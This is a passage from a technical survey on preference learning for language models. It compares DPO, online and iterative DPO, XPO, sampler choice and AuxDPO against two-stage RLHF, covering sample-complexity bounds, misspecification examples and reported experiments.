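The identity assumed shared features, so it does not cover cases where $d_R$ and $d_P$ differ. Suppose 10 numbers determine the reward and 1,000 determine the policy. At either rate, DPO's bound then requires 100 times as many comparisons to reach the same gap. Nika and colleagues expect the two dimensions to be similar when the policy makes one decision per prompt. They expect a larger difference in tasks with a sequence of decisions, where a simple reward may require a complicated policy. They prove bounds of the same form for such tasks when each decision has a predictable effect.

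But in the linear model this disadvantage comes from the choice of policy class. The policy features can reproduce the reward features, so there is a matrix $M$ with $\phi = M\psi$. Every policy that is optimal for some linear reward then has the form

$$\theta = \theta_{\text{ref}} + \frac{1}{\beta}M^\top\omega,$$

with only $d_R$ free numbers in $\omega$. If DPO searches these policies instead of the whole class, its loss is again identical to the reward model's, and it needs no more comparisons. A developer who knows $M$ can skip the reward model at no cost in labels. For a neural network nobody has such a matrix, and *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* knows of no practical way to confine the search to policies with simple rewards except to learn a simple reward first.

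## The case that the source of the responses matters more

Two-stage RLHF trains the policy on responses sampled from the policy itself, and some researchers think this explains most of the advantage that others credit to the reward model. If they are right, a direct method can gain most of that advantage by training on its own policy's responses, provided that a person or a model labels them.

### DPO in rounds

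The simplest procedure of this kind is online DPO. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, credit it to Guo and colleagues' *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (2024) and describe it as a loop:

1. Fit the policy to all the comparisons collected so far, using the DPO loss.
2. Take a new prompt and sample two responses from the fitted policy.
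3. Ask a labeller, which may be a person or another model, which response is better.
4. Add the comparison to the dataset and start again.

Iterative DPO follows the same steps but collects a large batch of pairs in each round and runs only a few rounds. The language-model experiments described below use it because refitting a large model after every comparison would be very slow.

The three-response example shows why the source of the pairs could matter. The reference policy gives C, the apology with a new date, only 4% of the time. Two responses drawn from it are identical about half the time, which wastes the label, and only about 77 of every 1,000 labeled pairs compare C with a different response. If the pairs come from the best policy, which gives C 25% of the time, about 375 do. These comparisons matter because a mistake about C ruined the policy in the earlier example.

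The policy changes from round to round, but the reference policy in the loss has to stay fixed. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, work out what happens if each round instead penalises distance from the previous round's policy. Every round then multiplies the probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ again, so after $K$ rounds

$$\pi_K \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{K r/\beta}.$$

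This is the best policy for a penalty of strength $\beta/K$, so the penalty weakens as training goes on. In the example, C's probability would rise from 25% after one round to 64% after two and 89% after three.

### How many labels the rounds can save

Kim and colleagues also provide a direct comparison of sample complexity. They consider policies of the form $\pi_\theta \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(\theta^\top\phi)$, with $\theta$ within a distance $R$ of zero, and ask how many comparisons bring the error in $\theta$ below $\varepsilon$. They assume that the best policy is in this class, that rewards are bounded, and that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Leaving out constants and most other factors, they find

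$$\text{fixed responses: } \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad\qquad \text{on-policy DPO: } \max\left\{\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C\ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right\}.$$

Here the coverage coefficient $C$ measures how much more the best policy's responses can vary, along some direction in feature space, than those of a policy up to a distance $R$ away.

Fewer comparisons are needed because each batch improves the coverage of the next. The first batch comes from the reference policy, which may cover the best policy badly, but about $C$ comparisons are enough to bring $\theta$ somewhat closer to its target. The updated policy has better coverage, so a second batch of the same size, drawn from that policy, reduces the error further, and so on. After a number of rounds that grows only with $\ln(R/\varepsilon)$, poor coverage is no longer a problem.

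For an illustration, take $C = 1{,}000$ and $R = 5$.

| Error $\varepsilon$ | Fixed responses | On-policy DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 3,900 |
| 0.01 | 10,000,000 | 250,000 |

Kim and colleagues call this an exponential separation because the coefficient $C$ is now multiplied by $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$. That is true of the samples needed to make up for poor coverage, but the total number of samples still grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ once $\varepsilon$ is small, so the reduction levels off at a factor of $C/R^2$, which is 40 here. The bound for fixed responses is also a worst case, with a reference policy chosen to make learning hard.

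The theorem's bound for fixed responses applies to every method that learns from comparisons of the reference policy's responses, including two-stage RLHF. On-policy responses therefore provide the saving only when they receive new preference labels.

The fresh labels also don't have to be entirely on-policy. Kim and colleagues analyse a variant that draws half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution, which they choose before training so that the pairs are informative in every direction of feature space. This variant needs only two rounds and about $dR^2/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons in $d$ dimensions, with no coverage coefficient. Computing the fixed distribution requires solving a separate problem for every prompt, over all its possible responses, so the method isn't practical for a language model as it stands. But it suggests that on-policy sampling is one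 of several ways to get informative pairs.

### Responses that the policy never tries

Online DPO still has to draw its first batch from the reference policy. Suppose a prompt has an ordinary response with reward 0 and a better one with reward 1, which the reference policy gives once in a million times. With $\beta = 0.01$, the best policy multiplies the ratio of the better response's probability to the ordinary one's by $e^{100}$, so it almost always gives the better response. But online DPO would need to sample about 500,000 pairs on average before the better response appeared in one, and nothing in the loss raises that response's probability until then.

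Xie and colleagues turn this into a theorem. For any $\beta$ below about 0.087, there is a problem with two responses on which online DPO has a constant probability of keeping a penalised gap of at least 1/8 for the first

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{1/(8\beta)}$$

rounds. That comes to about 134,000 rounds at $\beta = 0.01$, but only six at $\beta = 0.05$, so the result has force only when the penalty is weak. It holds for iterative DPO and DPO on a fixed dataset too, and Xie and colleagues note that two-stage RLHF with PPO fails for the same reason. On-policy sampling does not help a policy that never produces the response it needs to learn about.

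Their remedy, Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO), makes two changes to online DPO. In each round, one response comes from the current policy and the other, $\tilde y_i$, from the reference policy. The loss also gains a term:

$$\sum_i \Big[-\log\sigma\big(s_\pi(x_i,y_{w,i})-s_\pi(x_i,y_{l,i})\big) + \alpha\log\pi(\tilde y_i\mid x_i)\Big],$$

where $s_\pi$ is the implicit reward and $\alpha$ sets the strength of exploration. Minimising the new term lowers the probability of the responses that the reference policy usually gives. The probability has to go somewhere, so the policy starts to try responses that it would otherwise have neglected, as long as the comparisons don't count against them.

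Among policies that fit the comparisons about equally well, XPO favours the most optimistic one, meaning the one that implies the highest estimate of the best achievable penalised value. On a given prompt, that value is $\beta\log Z(x)$, the term that cancelled in the derivation of DPO. It equals the true reward of any response minus the best policy's implicit reward for that response. When a candidate policy replaces the best policy in this formula, the estimate rises as the candidate assigns lower probability to the reference policy's responses. The chosen policy earns a high reward if the optimism is correct, and otherwise the next comparisons reveal the mistake.

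XPO reaches a penalised gap of $\varepsilon$ after about

$$n \approx \frac{C_{\text{cov}}\log|\Pi|}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad C_{\text{cov}} = \min_\mu\,\max_{\pi\in\Pi,\;y}\,\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}$$

comparisons, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class and the formula leaves out, among other things, a factor that grows exponentially with the reward range. The coefficient $C_{\text{cov}}$, called coverability, is written here for one prompt. It asks how well the best conceivable sampling distribution $\mu$ would cover every policy in the class. In the three-response example it is at most 3, because a uniform distribution gives each response a third of the probability. With the reference policy in the place of $\mu$, the same ratio reaches 25, and in the one-in-a-million case the two figures are 2 and a million. XPO pays the smaller figure without having to know $\mu$.

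This improves on passive sampling, but the guarantee requires that the best policy is in the class, that no policy in the class departs too far from the reference policy, and that the learner minimises a loss that the new term makes non-convex. Xie and colleagues expect the minimisation to get harder as $\beta$ shrinks, which is when exploration is most needed. For a class of policies that can write any text, a general bound on $C_{\text{cov}}$ is the number of possible responses, so the guarantee is useful only if the policies in the class overlap heavily.

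The experimental evidence for the exploration term is weak. Xie and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds with the term (XPO) and without it (iterative DPO), using a preference model as the labeller. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares answers with those of a fixed competitor, XPO reached a length-corrected win rate of 29.4% and iterative DPO 27.3%. On Arena-Hard, they scored 27.2 and 24.9. Xie and colleagues warn that repeating a run with another random seed can shift such win rates by 3 or 4 points, which is more than either difference.

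*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* seems to contradict the need for exploration, although its online algorithm uses a reward model. In each round, the algorithm compares a response from the current policy with one from the reference policy, refits the reward model to all the comparisons, and switches to the exact best policy for the new reward. It has no exploration term, but the sum of its penalised gaps over $T$ rounds grows only in proportion to $\log T$. The proof relies on the penalty keeping optimal policies close to the reference policy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, every policy that is optimal for some reward gives each response between $e^{-1/\beta}$ and $e^{1/\beta}$ times its reference probability. Sampling from the reference policy therefore covers the responses of any such policy, producing each one at least $e^{-1/\beta}$ times as often as that policy would.

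The factor reappears in the bound on the total gap. It is 2.7 at $\beta = 1$, about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$ and more than $10^{43}$ at $\beta = 0.01$, so the theorem is consistent with Xie and colleagues' example. In the paper's simulations, which have six responses and $\beta = 1$, the greedy algorithm did nearly as well as optimistic ones, but exploration should matter least in that setting. The reward model doesn't explain the result either, because the greedy algorithm is XPO with $\alpha = 0$ when the reward and policy classes match.

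### Pairs that speed up training

The choice of response pairs affects how quickly training converges, as well as how much information the labels provide. *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (Shi, Zhou and Du, 2025) isolates the effect on convergence. Its policy has one free parameter per response, and the learner is given the exact preference probabilities, so labels are not scarce and the paper counts gradient steps instead.

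If the pairs are uniformly random, the error in every implicit reward difference after $T$ steps is at most $0.588^T$. The obstacle to going faster is the shape of the logistic function. Where one response is much better than the other, the curve is nearly flat, so even a large error in the reward difference $z$ barely changes the predicted preference and gives a weak correction. The slope of the curve satisfies

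$$\frac{1}{\sigma'(z)} = 2 + e^{z} + e^{-z},$$

so choosing each pair with a frequency proportional to the right-hand side would cancel the effect. A mixture of two samplers does exactly this. Uniform pairs supply the 2. The rest comes from drawing one response with probability proportional to $e^{r}$ and the other with probability proportional to $e^{-r}$, which produces more lopsided pairs.

Nobody knows the true reward, so the practical version uses the current policy's implicit reward. After $T$ steps, its error is at most $0.611^{2^T-1}$, where the exponent roughly doubles with each step. After five steps the bound is about $2\times 10^{-7}$, compared with 0.07 for uniform pairs. Uniform pairs need 29 steps to reach the same level. When the gradients are noisy, Shi, Zhou and Du prove that the mixed samplers quickly reduce the error to a multiple of the noise, but they don't prove a matching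 result for how badly uniform sampling does.

This theorem does not favour on-policy responses as such. In the authors' own classification, DPO on the reference policy's responses and on-policy DPO both count as uniform sampling, over differently weighted sets of responses. Another of their results bears more directly on the weighting. The penalised gap is at most

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^\star,\;y'\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\,r^\star(x,y)-r^\star(x,y')-\big(s_\theta(x,y)-s_\theta(x,y')\big)\big],$$

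the average error in the implicit reward difference between a response from the best policy and one from the current policy. An error on a response that neither policy gives costs nothing. Training on the current policy's responses reduces errors where the policy would actually suffer from them, and this could help even when the labels contain no new information.

### Experiments with fixed and on-policy responses

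Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test of that possibility in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They trained policies with IPO, a relative of DPO that replaces the logistic loss with a squared one. One group learned from a fixed dataset, and the other learned from on-policy responses ranked by a preference model trained on that dataset. Both groups used the same loss and list of hyperparameters, and neither received additional human labels.

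Tang and colleagues compared the policies at equal KL divergence from the starting model on four datasets of human judgements: Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, a summarisation dataset from OpenAI and one from the Chatbot Arena website. A separate "golden" preference model stood in for the true preferences. On all four datasets, both the on-policy and fixed-data groups improved at first and then got worse as they moved further from the starting model, but the on-policy group generally did better at a given distance and reached a higher peak. The difference was larger for summarisation and helpfulness than for the other two. The fixed-data group had an advantage in tuning, since its results pooled a sweep over hyperparameters while the on-policy group used a single setting.

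Neither the wider coverage of on-policy data nor the quality of the fixed responses convincingly explained the difference between on-policy training and training on fixed data. The difference persisted with larger policies and with a different kind of loss. Policies trained on fixed data were better than the on-policy ones at identifying the preferred response in a pair, but they wrote worse responses. Replacing the fixed responses with ones close to those of the starting model did help.

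This supports the view that the source of the responses matters more, but Tang and colleagues' on-policy group also had a preference model, which the other group lacked. The successful repair suggests that the source made the difference, but new responses need new labels, which the original comparisons cannot supply.

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) took up the same question in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* because earlier results conflicted. Some studies found on-policy reinforcement learning important, while others found that contrastive training on fixed data, or even plain supervised training, was enough. After comparing methods on toy problems and full-scale language models, they group on-policy sampling with methods that push down the probability of bad responses. They describe both as mode-seeking, meaning that they concentrate probability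 on some of the good responses instead of spreading it over everything in the data. DPO pushes down the rejected response, so it has part of this property even on a fixed dataset.

Shi, Zhou and Du come closer to isolating the effect of the response source. They ran three rounds of DPO in which a reward model labelled every pair, and varied only the policies that generated the responses. The table gives final win rates against the reference model on test prompts, averaged over three random seeds.

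| Dataset | Pairs from the reference policy | Pairs from the current policy | Mixed sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-RLHF | 73.3% | 78.3% | 80.7% |
| Iterative-Prompt | 79.0% | 83.5% | 84.4% |

Moving from the reference policy's responses to on-policy ones raised the win rate by about 5 points on both datasets, well beyond the variation between seeds. The mixed sampler's further gain on the second dataset is smaller than that variation. All the win rates come from the same reward model that supplied the labels, so they measure how well each policy learned that model's preferences. This is a fair test of learning efficiency, but it doesn't show whether people would notice the difference.

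Kim and colleagues found larger effects, but with unequal numbers of labels. In a summarisation task modelled on Guo and colleagues' work, a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model labelled pairs for a policy of about a billion parameters. On-policy DPO collected a new batch in each of five rounds and kept improving. The comparison policy trained for five passes on the first batch alone, and levelled off or got worse after the first pass. Because it trained on one fifth as many labels, the difference could be due to the source of the responses, the number of labels, or both.

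The same authors also tested general chat with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which started with a 32.0% win rate on AlpacaEval 2. On-policy DPO raised this to 39.8% after one round, 43.2% after two and 45.4% after three, while three passes over fixed data raised it to 41.3%. On-policy training was therefore behind after its first round, when it had also done less training, and moved ahead only with later batches. Xie and colleagues' run of iterative DPO similarly went from 9.1% to 23.3% in the first round and gained only 4 points over the next two. The first batch comes from the starting model, so most of the improvement in these runs required no responses from an updated policy. This fits Tang and colleagues' finding that much of what fixed datasets lack is responses close to the starting model.

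### Where the labels come from

In the experiments of Tang, Shi, Kim and Xie, a model labelled the on-policy pairs. The obvious objection is that the procedure still uses a reward model, but at a different step.

When the labeller is a reward model $\hat r$, the objection is correct almost by definition. If the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with $\hat r$ as the reward, then with enough labels the DPO loss is lowest at the best policy for $\hat r$, which is also the target of PPO in the second stage of two-stage RLHF. Online DPO with a reward model as its labeller is therefore two-stage RLHF with a different optimiser.

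Having the policy label its own responses doesn't avoid this. If the labels follow the probabilities given by the policy's implicit reward, its predictions are already correct on average, and the expected gradient of the DPO loss is zero. The policy can only learn from labels that follow different probabilities.

Counting human judgements makes the comparison clearer. Let $n$ be the number of comparisons in the original dataset, and suppose an online method runs $K$ rounds of $m$ pairs each.

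| Procedure | Human labels before training | Human labels during training |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on the fixed dataset | $n$ | 0 |
| Two-stage RLHF | $n$ | 0 |
| Online DPO, labelled by a reward model | $n$, used to train the reward model | 0 |
| Online DPO, labelled by people | none required | $Km$ |

Tang and colleagues compared the first row with the third, using equal human labels, and the route with a preference model did better. Shi, Zhou and Du used a reward model on both sides of their comparison, as did Kim and colleagues, so any human labels behind it count equally for both sides. Xie and colleagues ran three rounds of about 20,000 prompts each, so replacing their preference model with people would have taken about 60,000 new judgements. Kim and colleagues' theorem on sample complexity describes learning from fresh human labels, which none of these four experiments collected.

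When a general-purpose language model labels the responses, as in Guo and colleagues' work, it is harder to count the human comparisons a method uses. The developer may collect none, but the model's labels depend on whatever human feedback went into its own training. Two-stage RLHF could save as many comparisons by training its reward model on the same model's labels.

The objection does not show that a separate reward model is what gives two-stage RLHF its advantage. In Shi, Zhou and Du's experiments, on-policy responses still improved DPO by about 5 points when the labeller was the same. Much of DPO's disadvantage may therefore come from its fixed responses rather than its loss. But a developer who wants on-policy responses without paying for fresh human labels needs another way to judge them, usually a reward model.

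The reward model also limits what the extra rounds can achieve. Kim and colleagues analyse methods that fit the policy to a reward model's score differences without converting them into yes-or-no labels. Because the scores contain no labelling noise, the error shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of scored pairs, compared with $1/\sqrt{n}$ for on-policy DPO. It stops shrinking when it reaches the reward model's own error. Reducing it further requires a better reward model, which usually requires more human comparisons.

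## When the true reward or the best policy is outside the model class

When the reward class and the policy class do not match, two-stage RLHF and DPO can return different policies, and the result depends on which rewards and which policies the classes exclude.

### Two meanings of realizability

Two-stage RLHF needs the true reward to be in its reward class $\mathcal{F}$. Whether its policy class contains the optimal policy matters less, because the policy stage only searches for the best policy in that class.

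DPO needs its policy class $\Pi$ to contain the best penalised policy $\pi^\star$. Whether it does depends on the reference policy and $\beta$ as well as the reward, because $\pi^\star$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r^\star/\beta}$. In the example of the student's email, the best policy multiplies the odds of C against A by 16 at $\beta = 0.5$ and by about a million at $\beta = 0.1$. A policy class could contain the first policy but not the second, even though the true reward is the same.

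Shi and colleagues work out which route does better under each combination. They assume that both routes have unlimited comparisons of the reference policy's responses and are optimised exactly, so any remaining loss comes from the limits of the model classes.

| True reward in the reward class | Best policy in the policy class | Penalised value with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | equal, and the best possible |
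| yes | no | two-stage RLHF at least as good |
| no | yes | DPO at least as good |
| no | no | no fixed order, but equal if the classes match |

With unlimited data, the logistic loss is lowest at the true preference probabilities, so a learner finds them if its model class contains them. If the reward class contains the true reward and the policy class contains the best policy $\pi^\star$, then learning a reward model first and learning the policy directly both reach $\pi^\star$.

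When the reward class contains the true reward $r^\star$ but the policy class $\Pi$ does not contain the best policy, two-stage RLHF learns $r^\star$ and then picks the policy in $\Pi$ with the highest penalised value. DPO also picks from $\Pi$, so it can at best match that value. It may fall short because it picks the policy whose implicit reward best predicts the labels, which need not be the policy with the highest penalised value.

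If the policy class contains the optimal policy $\pi^\star$ but the reward class does not contain the true reward, DPO finds $\pi^\star$. Two-stage RLHF optimises an inaccurate reward and may therefore learn a worse policy.

### A policy with too few parameters

To show that the differences can be real, Shi and colleagues use a prompt with two equally good responses and one bad one. Let the good responses have reward 1 and the bad one 0, let the reference policy give each a third of the probability, and let $\beta = 0.1$. The policy has a single adjustable number $x$:

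$$\pi_x(\text{good}_1),\;\pi_x(\text{good}_2),\;\pi_x(\text{bad}) \;\propto\; e^{x/2},\; e^{-x/2},\; 1.$$

The log-probability of the bad response is always midway between those of the two good responses, so the policy cannot give both good responses a higher probability than the bad one.

DPO's loss has a gradient in $x$ proportional to

$$\sigma(\beta x) + \sigma(\beta x/2) - 1,$$

which is zero only at $x = 0$. Comparisons of the first good response with the bad one push $x$ up, and comparisons of the second push it down by the same amount. Comparisons between the two good responses come out as ties, which also favour $x = 0$. DPO therefore returns the reference policy, however bad the third response is.

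Two-stage RLHF knows the rewards and gives up on one of the good responses in order to avoid the bad one.

| Policy | First good response | Second good response | Bad response | Penalised value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.667 |
| Two-stage RLHF | nearly 100% | nearly 0% | nearly 0% | 0.890 |
| Best of all policies | 50% | 50% | nearly 0% | 0.959 |

The reference policy is also a stationary point of the penalised objective, so a policy stage that started there and computed exact gradients would leave the policy unchanged. But this point is unstable, so sampling noise would be enough to move the policy away from it.

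DPO does better when the reward model is restricted instead of the policy. Suppose the policy can be any distribution, but the reward model must give the bad response a score midway between those of the two good ones. The reward model then learns the same score for all three, so the policy stage returns the reference policy, which has a value of 0.667. DPO finds the best policy, which has a value of 0.959.

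On-policy responses and fresh labels do not always help DPO when its policy class is too small. Shi and colleagues repeat the first example with a reward of 12 for the good responses, $\beta = 1$ and $x$ kept between −4 and 4. They run online DPO with PILAF, a close relative of the mixed sampler in *The Crucial Role of Samplers*. Online DPO still settles at $x = 0$, with a penalised value of 8.0, while two-stage RLHF moves $x$ to one of its limits and reaches 9.9. If $x$ rises above zero, the ties between the good responses count against the policy and push $x$ back towards zero. Using plain on-policy pairs instead has the same effect.

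This limits the case for on-policy responses, which leave the policy class and the loss as they were.

### When both classes are wrong

When the classes match, the two routes still reach the same policy, but online DPO can do better than both. Shi and colleagues change the rewards in the last example to 24, 12 and 0, so the first response is clearly the best. DPO on the reference policy's responses stops at about $x = 1.5$, because raising $x$ further would worsen the policy's predictions for comparisons between the second response and the bad one. An on-policy sampler draws the second response less often as $x$ rises, so these comparisons lose their influence and $x$ goes to its limit of 4. This raises the penalised value from 15.6 to 20.3.

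Refitting a reward model to the same new pairs would produce the same function as online DPO, so the example is a reason to collect new comparisons rather than reuse the old ones, with or without a reward model.

Shi and colleagues construct examples showing that when one class contains the other, either two-stage RLHF or DPO can perform better. In one example, the reward class contains a single reward, which wrongly scores one of two good responses far above the other. Two-stage RLHF gets a value of 0.729 from this wrong reward, against 0.667 for DPO, because the mistake happens to move the policy away from the bad response. In another, a richer reward class makes two-stage RLHF worse than DPO, but by less than 0.00001. These examples show that neither method is always better, but they don't show how large the differences would be in a language model.

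They also show that a reward that predicts preferences better need not produce a better policy. Shi and colleagues explain why. When the policy class can represent the best policy for every candidate reward, improving the penalised value has the same gradient, up to a constant factor, as reducing

$$\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_\phi}\Big[\big(r^\star(x,y)-r^\star(x,y')-r_\phi(x,y)+r_\phi(x,y')\big)^2\Big],$$

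where $\pi_\phi$ is the policy that the reward $r_\phi$ produces and the gradient treats the sampling distribution as fixed. Reward-model training and DPO both differ from this target in two ways. They use pairs from the dataset instead of pairs from the resulting policy, and they measure errors in preference probabilities, which hardly respond to errors in large reward differences. When the class contains the truth, neither difference matters with unlimited data, because every error can go to zero.

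### Which class is more likely to be inadequate

Shi and colleagues argue that a policy is more prone to misspecification than a reward model of the same size. A policy writes one token at a time, so the best policy has to take account at each token of everything that could follow. It multiplies the reference probability of the next token by $e^{q^\star/\beta}$ and rescales, where

$$q^\star(\text{text so far}) = \beta\log\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid \text{text so far})}\big[e^{r^\star(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

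and the average runs over the ways in which the reference policy might complete the text.

In the email example, the plain apology (B) and the apology with a new date (C) could begin with the same words. The reference policy continues those words to B eight times as often as to C, so their $q^\star$ is 0.84 at $\beta = 0.5$. If it continued to each equally often, $q^\star$ would be 1.15. The finished responses have the same rewards in both cases, so a reward model would have the same target, but the policy would have a different one.

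This supports the view that a reward is simpler than a policy. However, developers often use a reward model much smaller than the policy, as in the early OpenAI system mentioned above. The smaller network may be unable to represent the reward, even if the reward is simpler.

Shi and colleagues test the four combinations with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters). They fine-tune it on 5,000 question-and-answer examples from a safety dataset and use an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They weaken the policy class by freezing the first half of the policy's layers, and the reward class by training only the reward model's last block and scoring layer. In the strong-reward condition, two-stage RLHF uses the harmlessness model itself as its reward.

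Over three random seeds, two-stage RLHF did better than online DPO when the reward model was strong and the policy was weak. Online DPO did better when only the policy was strong and also when both were weak. Shi and colleagues attribute the latter result to a particularly weak reward model. When both were strong, two-stage RLHF gained a clear advantage as the researchers scaled up the rewards.

The pattern agrees with the theory, but the experiment is an easy test of it. In the strong-reward condition, two-stage RLHF is given the true reward instead of learning it from comparisons, so the result is not evidence about how many comparisons a reward model would need. Freezing layers also makes a network less flexible, but the network may still be able to represent the best policy.

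### How often each pair appears

In Shi and colleagues' first example, DPO fails to improve the policy. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO can also make the policy worse than the one it started from. Gopalan and colleagues describe their result as stronger because Shi and colleagues' example relies on a symmetric reward.

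Their starting point is a description of what DPO computes with unlimited data. Let $n_{y,y'}$ be the relative number of comparisons between $y$ and $y'$, and let $p^\star$ and $p_s$ be the preference probabilities under the true reward and under an implicit reward $s$. For one prompt, DPO solves

$$\min_{s}\;\sum_{y,y'} n_{y,y'}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p^\star(y\succ y')\,\|\,p_s(y\succ y')\big)$$

over the implicit rewards of the policies in its class. If the true reward is among them, every term can be zero and the counts have no effect. Otherwise DPO has to trade errors on one pair against errors on another, and the counts set the terms of the trade.

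The example has three responses, which we can call best, middle and worst, with rewards 3, 2 and 1. The reference policy gives each a third of the probability. The policy again has one parameter:

$$\pi_\theta(\text{best}),\;\pi_\theta(\text{middle}),\;\pi_\theta(\text{worst})\;\propto\; e^{-\theta},\;e^{\theta},\;1.$$

A positive $\theta$ makes the middle response more likely and the best one less likely, and a negative $\theta$ does the opposite. The expected reward starts at 2.

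Comparisons of the best response with the middle or worst one favour a negative $\theta$. But people also prefer the middle response to the worst, and the policy can match this preference only with a positive $\theta$. If the dataset mostly compares middle with worst, DPO learns a positive $\theta$. The following figures are for $\beta = 1$, with the counts in the order best–middle, middle–worst, best–worst.

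| Policy | $\theta$ | Best | Middle | Worst | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO, counts 1 : 1 : 1 | −0.43 | 48% | 21% | 31% | 2.17 |
| DPO, counts 10 : 1 : 1 | −0.49 | 50% | 19% | 31% | 2.19 |
| DPO, counts 1 : 10 : 1 | 0.40 | 21% | 47% | 32% | 1.90 |
| Two-stage RLHF, true reward learned | −1.00 | 66% | 9% | 25% | 2.42 |

With counts of 1 : 10 : 1, DPO lowers the probability of the best response and ends with less expected reward than the reference policy. The penalised value is also lower, because the penalty can only reduce it. More labels in the same proportions would not help. Poor coverage is not the cause, because every response appears in the data.

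Two-stage RLHF avoids the problem here because its reward model can give each response its own score, so it learns the true rewards regardless of the proportions. If the reward model were confined to the same one-parameter family as the policy, two-stage RLHF would have the same error as DPO.

The failure also requires quite a lopsided dataset. DPO moves in the wrong direction only if the number of middle–worst comparisons exceeds twice the number of best–middle comparisons plus about 1.65 times the number of best–worst comparisons. Pairs sampled from a uniform reference policy would be balanced, and DPO would then improve the policy.

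An uneven reference policy affects both how often each pair is sampled and which sign of $\theta$ raises the expected reward. Suppose the policy gives the best response with probability $q$ and splits the rest equally between the other two. DPO on pairs sampled from it makes $\theta$ positive when $q$ is below about 12%. A small positive $\theta$ raises the expected reward when $q$ is below about 11%, because it lowers the probability of the worst response more than that of the best. DPO therefore harms the policy only when $q$ is between about 11% and 12%.

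This example is therefore mainly a warning about pairs whose frequencies differ from those of the reference policy, as they may when other models wrote the responses or someone selected the pairs. In Shi and colleagues' first example, the pairs do come from the reference policy, but DPO still fails because a weak penalty makes the best available policy very different from the reference.

### AuxDPO

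Gopalan and colleagues propose a repair that keeps the direct approach. When $\beta$ is large, the trained policy stays close to the reference policy, and many different rewards lead the policy stage to the same result. Two rewards are equivalent in this sense if their difference $\delta$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\delta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big] = 0,$$

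averaged over prompts. The gradient describes how a small change in each parameter would alter the log-probability of a response. A difference that satisfies the equation gives the policy no reason to change any of its parameters.

DPO does not need to match the true reward exactly, then. It only needs an implicit reward equivalent to it. AuxDPO adds a trainable offset for every response in the dataset, so that the loss on a pair becomes

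$$-\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w)-s_\theta(x,y_l)+\delta_w-\delta_l\big),$$

and a penalty keeps the offsets close to satisfying the equation. The offsets account for the part of the preferences that the policy cannot express. Developers discard them after training.

In the three-response example, the equation requires the best and middle responses to have the same offset. Relative to the worst response, the true rewards are 2 for the best and 1 for the middle. Subtracting an offset of 1.5 from both leaves 0.5 and −0.5, which the policy can represent with $\theta = -0.5$ at $\beta = 1$. The fit is exact for every pair, so the counts no longer matter, and the expected reward rises to 2.20. Two-stage RLHF moves twice as far because the equivalence is only approximate at this $\beta$. The two answers converge as $\beta$ grows.

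The argument is harder to apply to a large model. In full fine-tuning, a model usually has far more parameters than the dataset has responses, so the equation imposes more conditions than there are offsets. The only exact solution is then usually to set every offset to zero, which is ordinary DPO. Gopalan and colleagues replace the equation with a softer penalty on each batch and keep the offsets from shrinking to zero, so their guarantee does not directly cover the method they run. The guarantee also assumes unlimited data, so it gives no estimate of how many comparisons are needed.

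The experiments use two Llama models, with 8 billion and 1 billion parameters, and a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each model is trained either on part of the benchmark data or on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, then tested on how often it scores the preferred response in a pair above the other. AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve combinations of model, benchmark and training data. For the smallest model, training on UltraFeedback with DPO reduced accuracy on the RewardBench 2 benchmark by 8% relative to the starting model, while AuxDPO raised it by 18%.

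They also scored the 8-billion-parameter model's own answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in subjects such as law and chemistry. Accuracy was 25.4% before training. Training on UltraFeedback raised it to 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. Training on MMLU-Pro data raised it to 46.6% and 52.0%, respectively.

AuxDPO's advantage was especially clear when training was limited to the last layer or a small set of added weights, as we would expect if the method corrects for a policy class that is too small. But the offsets might also help by absorbing mislabelled comparisons. The experiments show that AuxDPO improves on DPO, but they don't include two-stage RLHF, so they don't show whether AuxDPO matches it.

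### An error that shrinks with beta

Nika and colleagues reach a conclusion more favourable to DPO. In their linear setting, they suppose that the true reward is not in the reward class and that the best approximation is wrong by at most $\epsilon_{\text{app}}$ for any response. Leaving out some constants and logarithms, their bounds on the penalised gap are

$$\text{two-stage RLHF: } \Lambda_R\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}} + 2\epsilon_{\text{app}},$$

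$$\text{DPO: } \Lambda_P\,\frac{d_P}{\beta n} + \min\big\{2\epsilon_{\text{app}},\; c\,\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\theta^\star}\,\|\,\pi^\star)\big\}.$$

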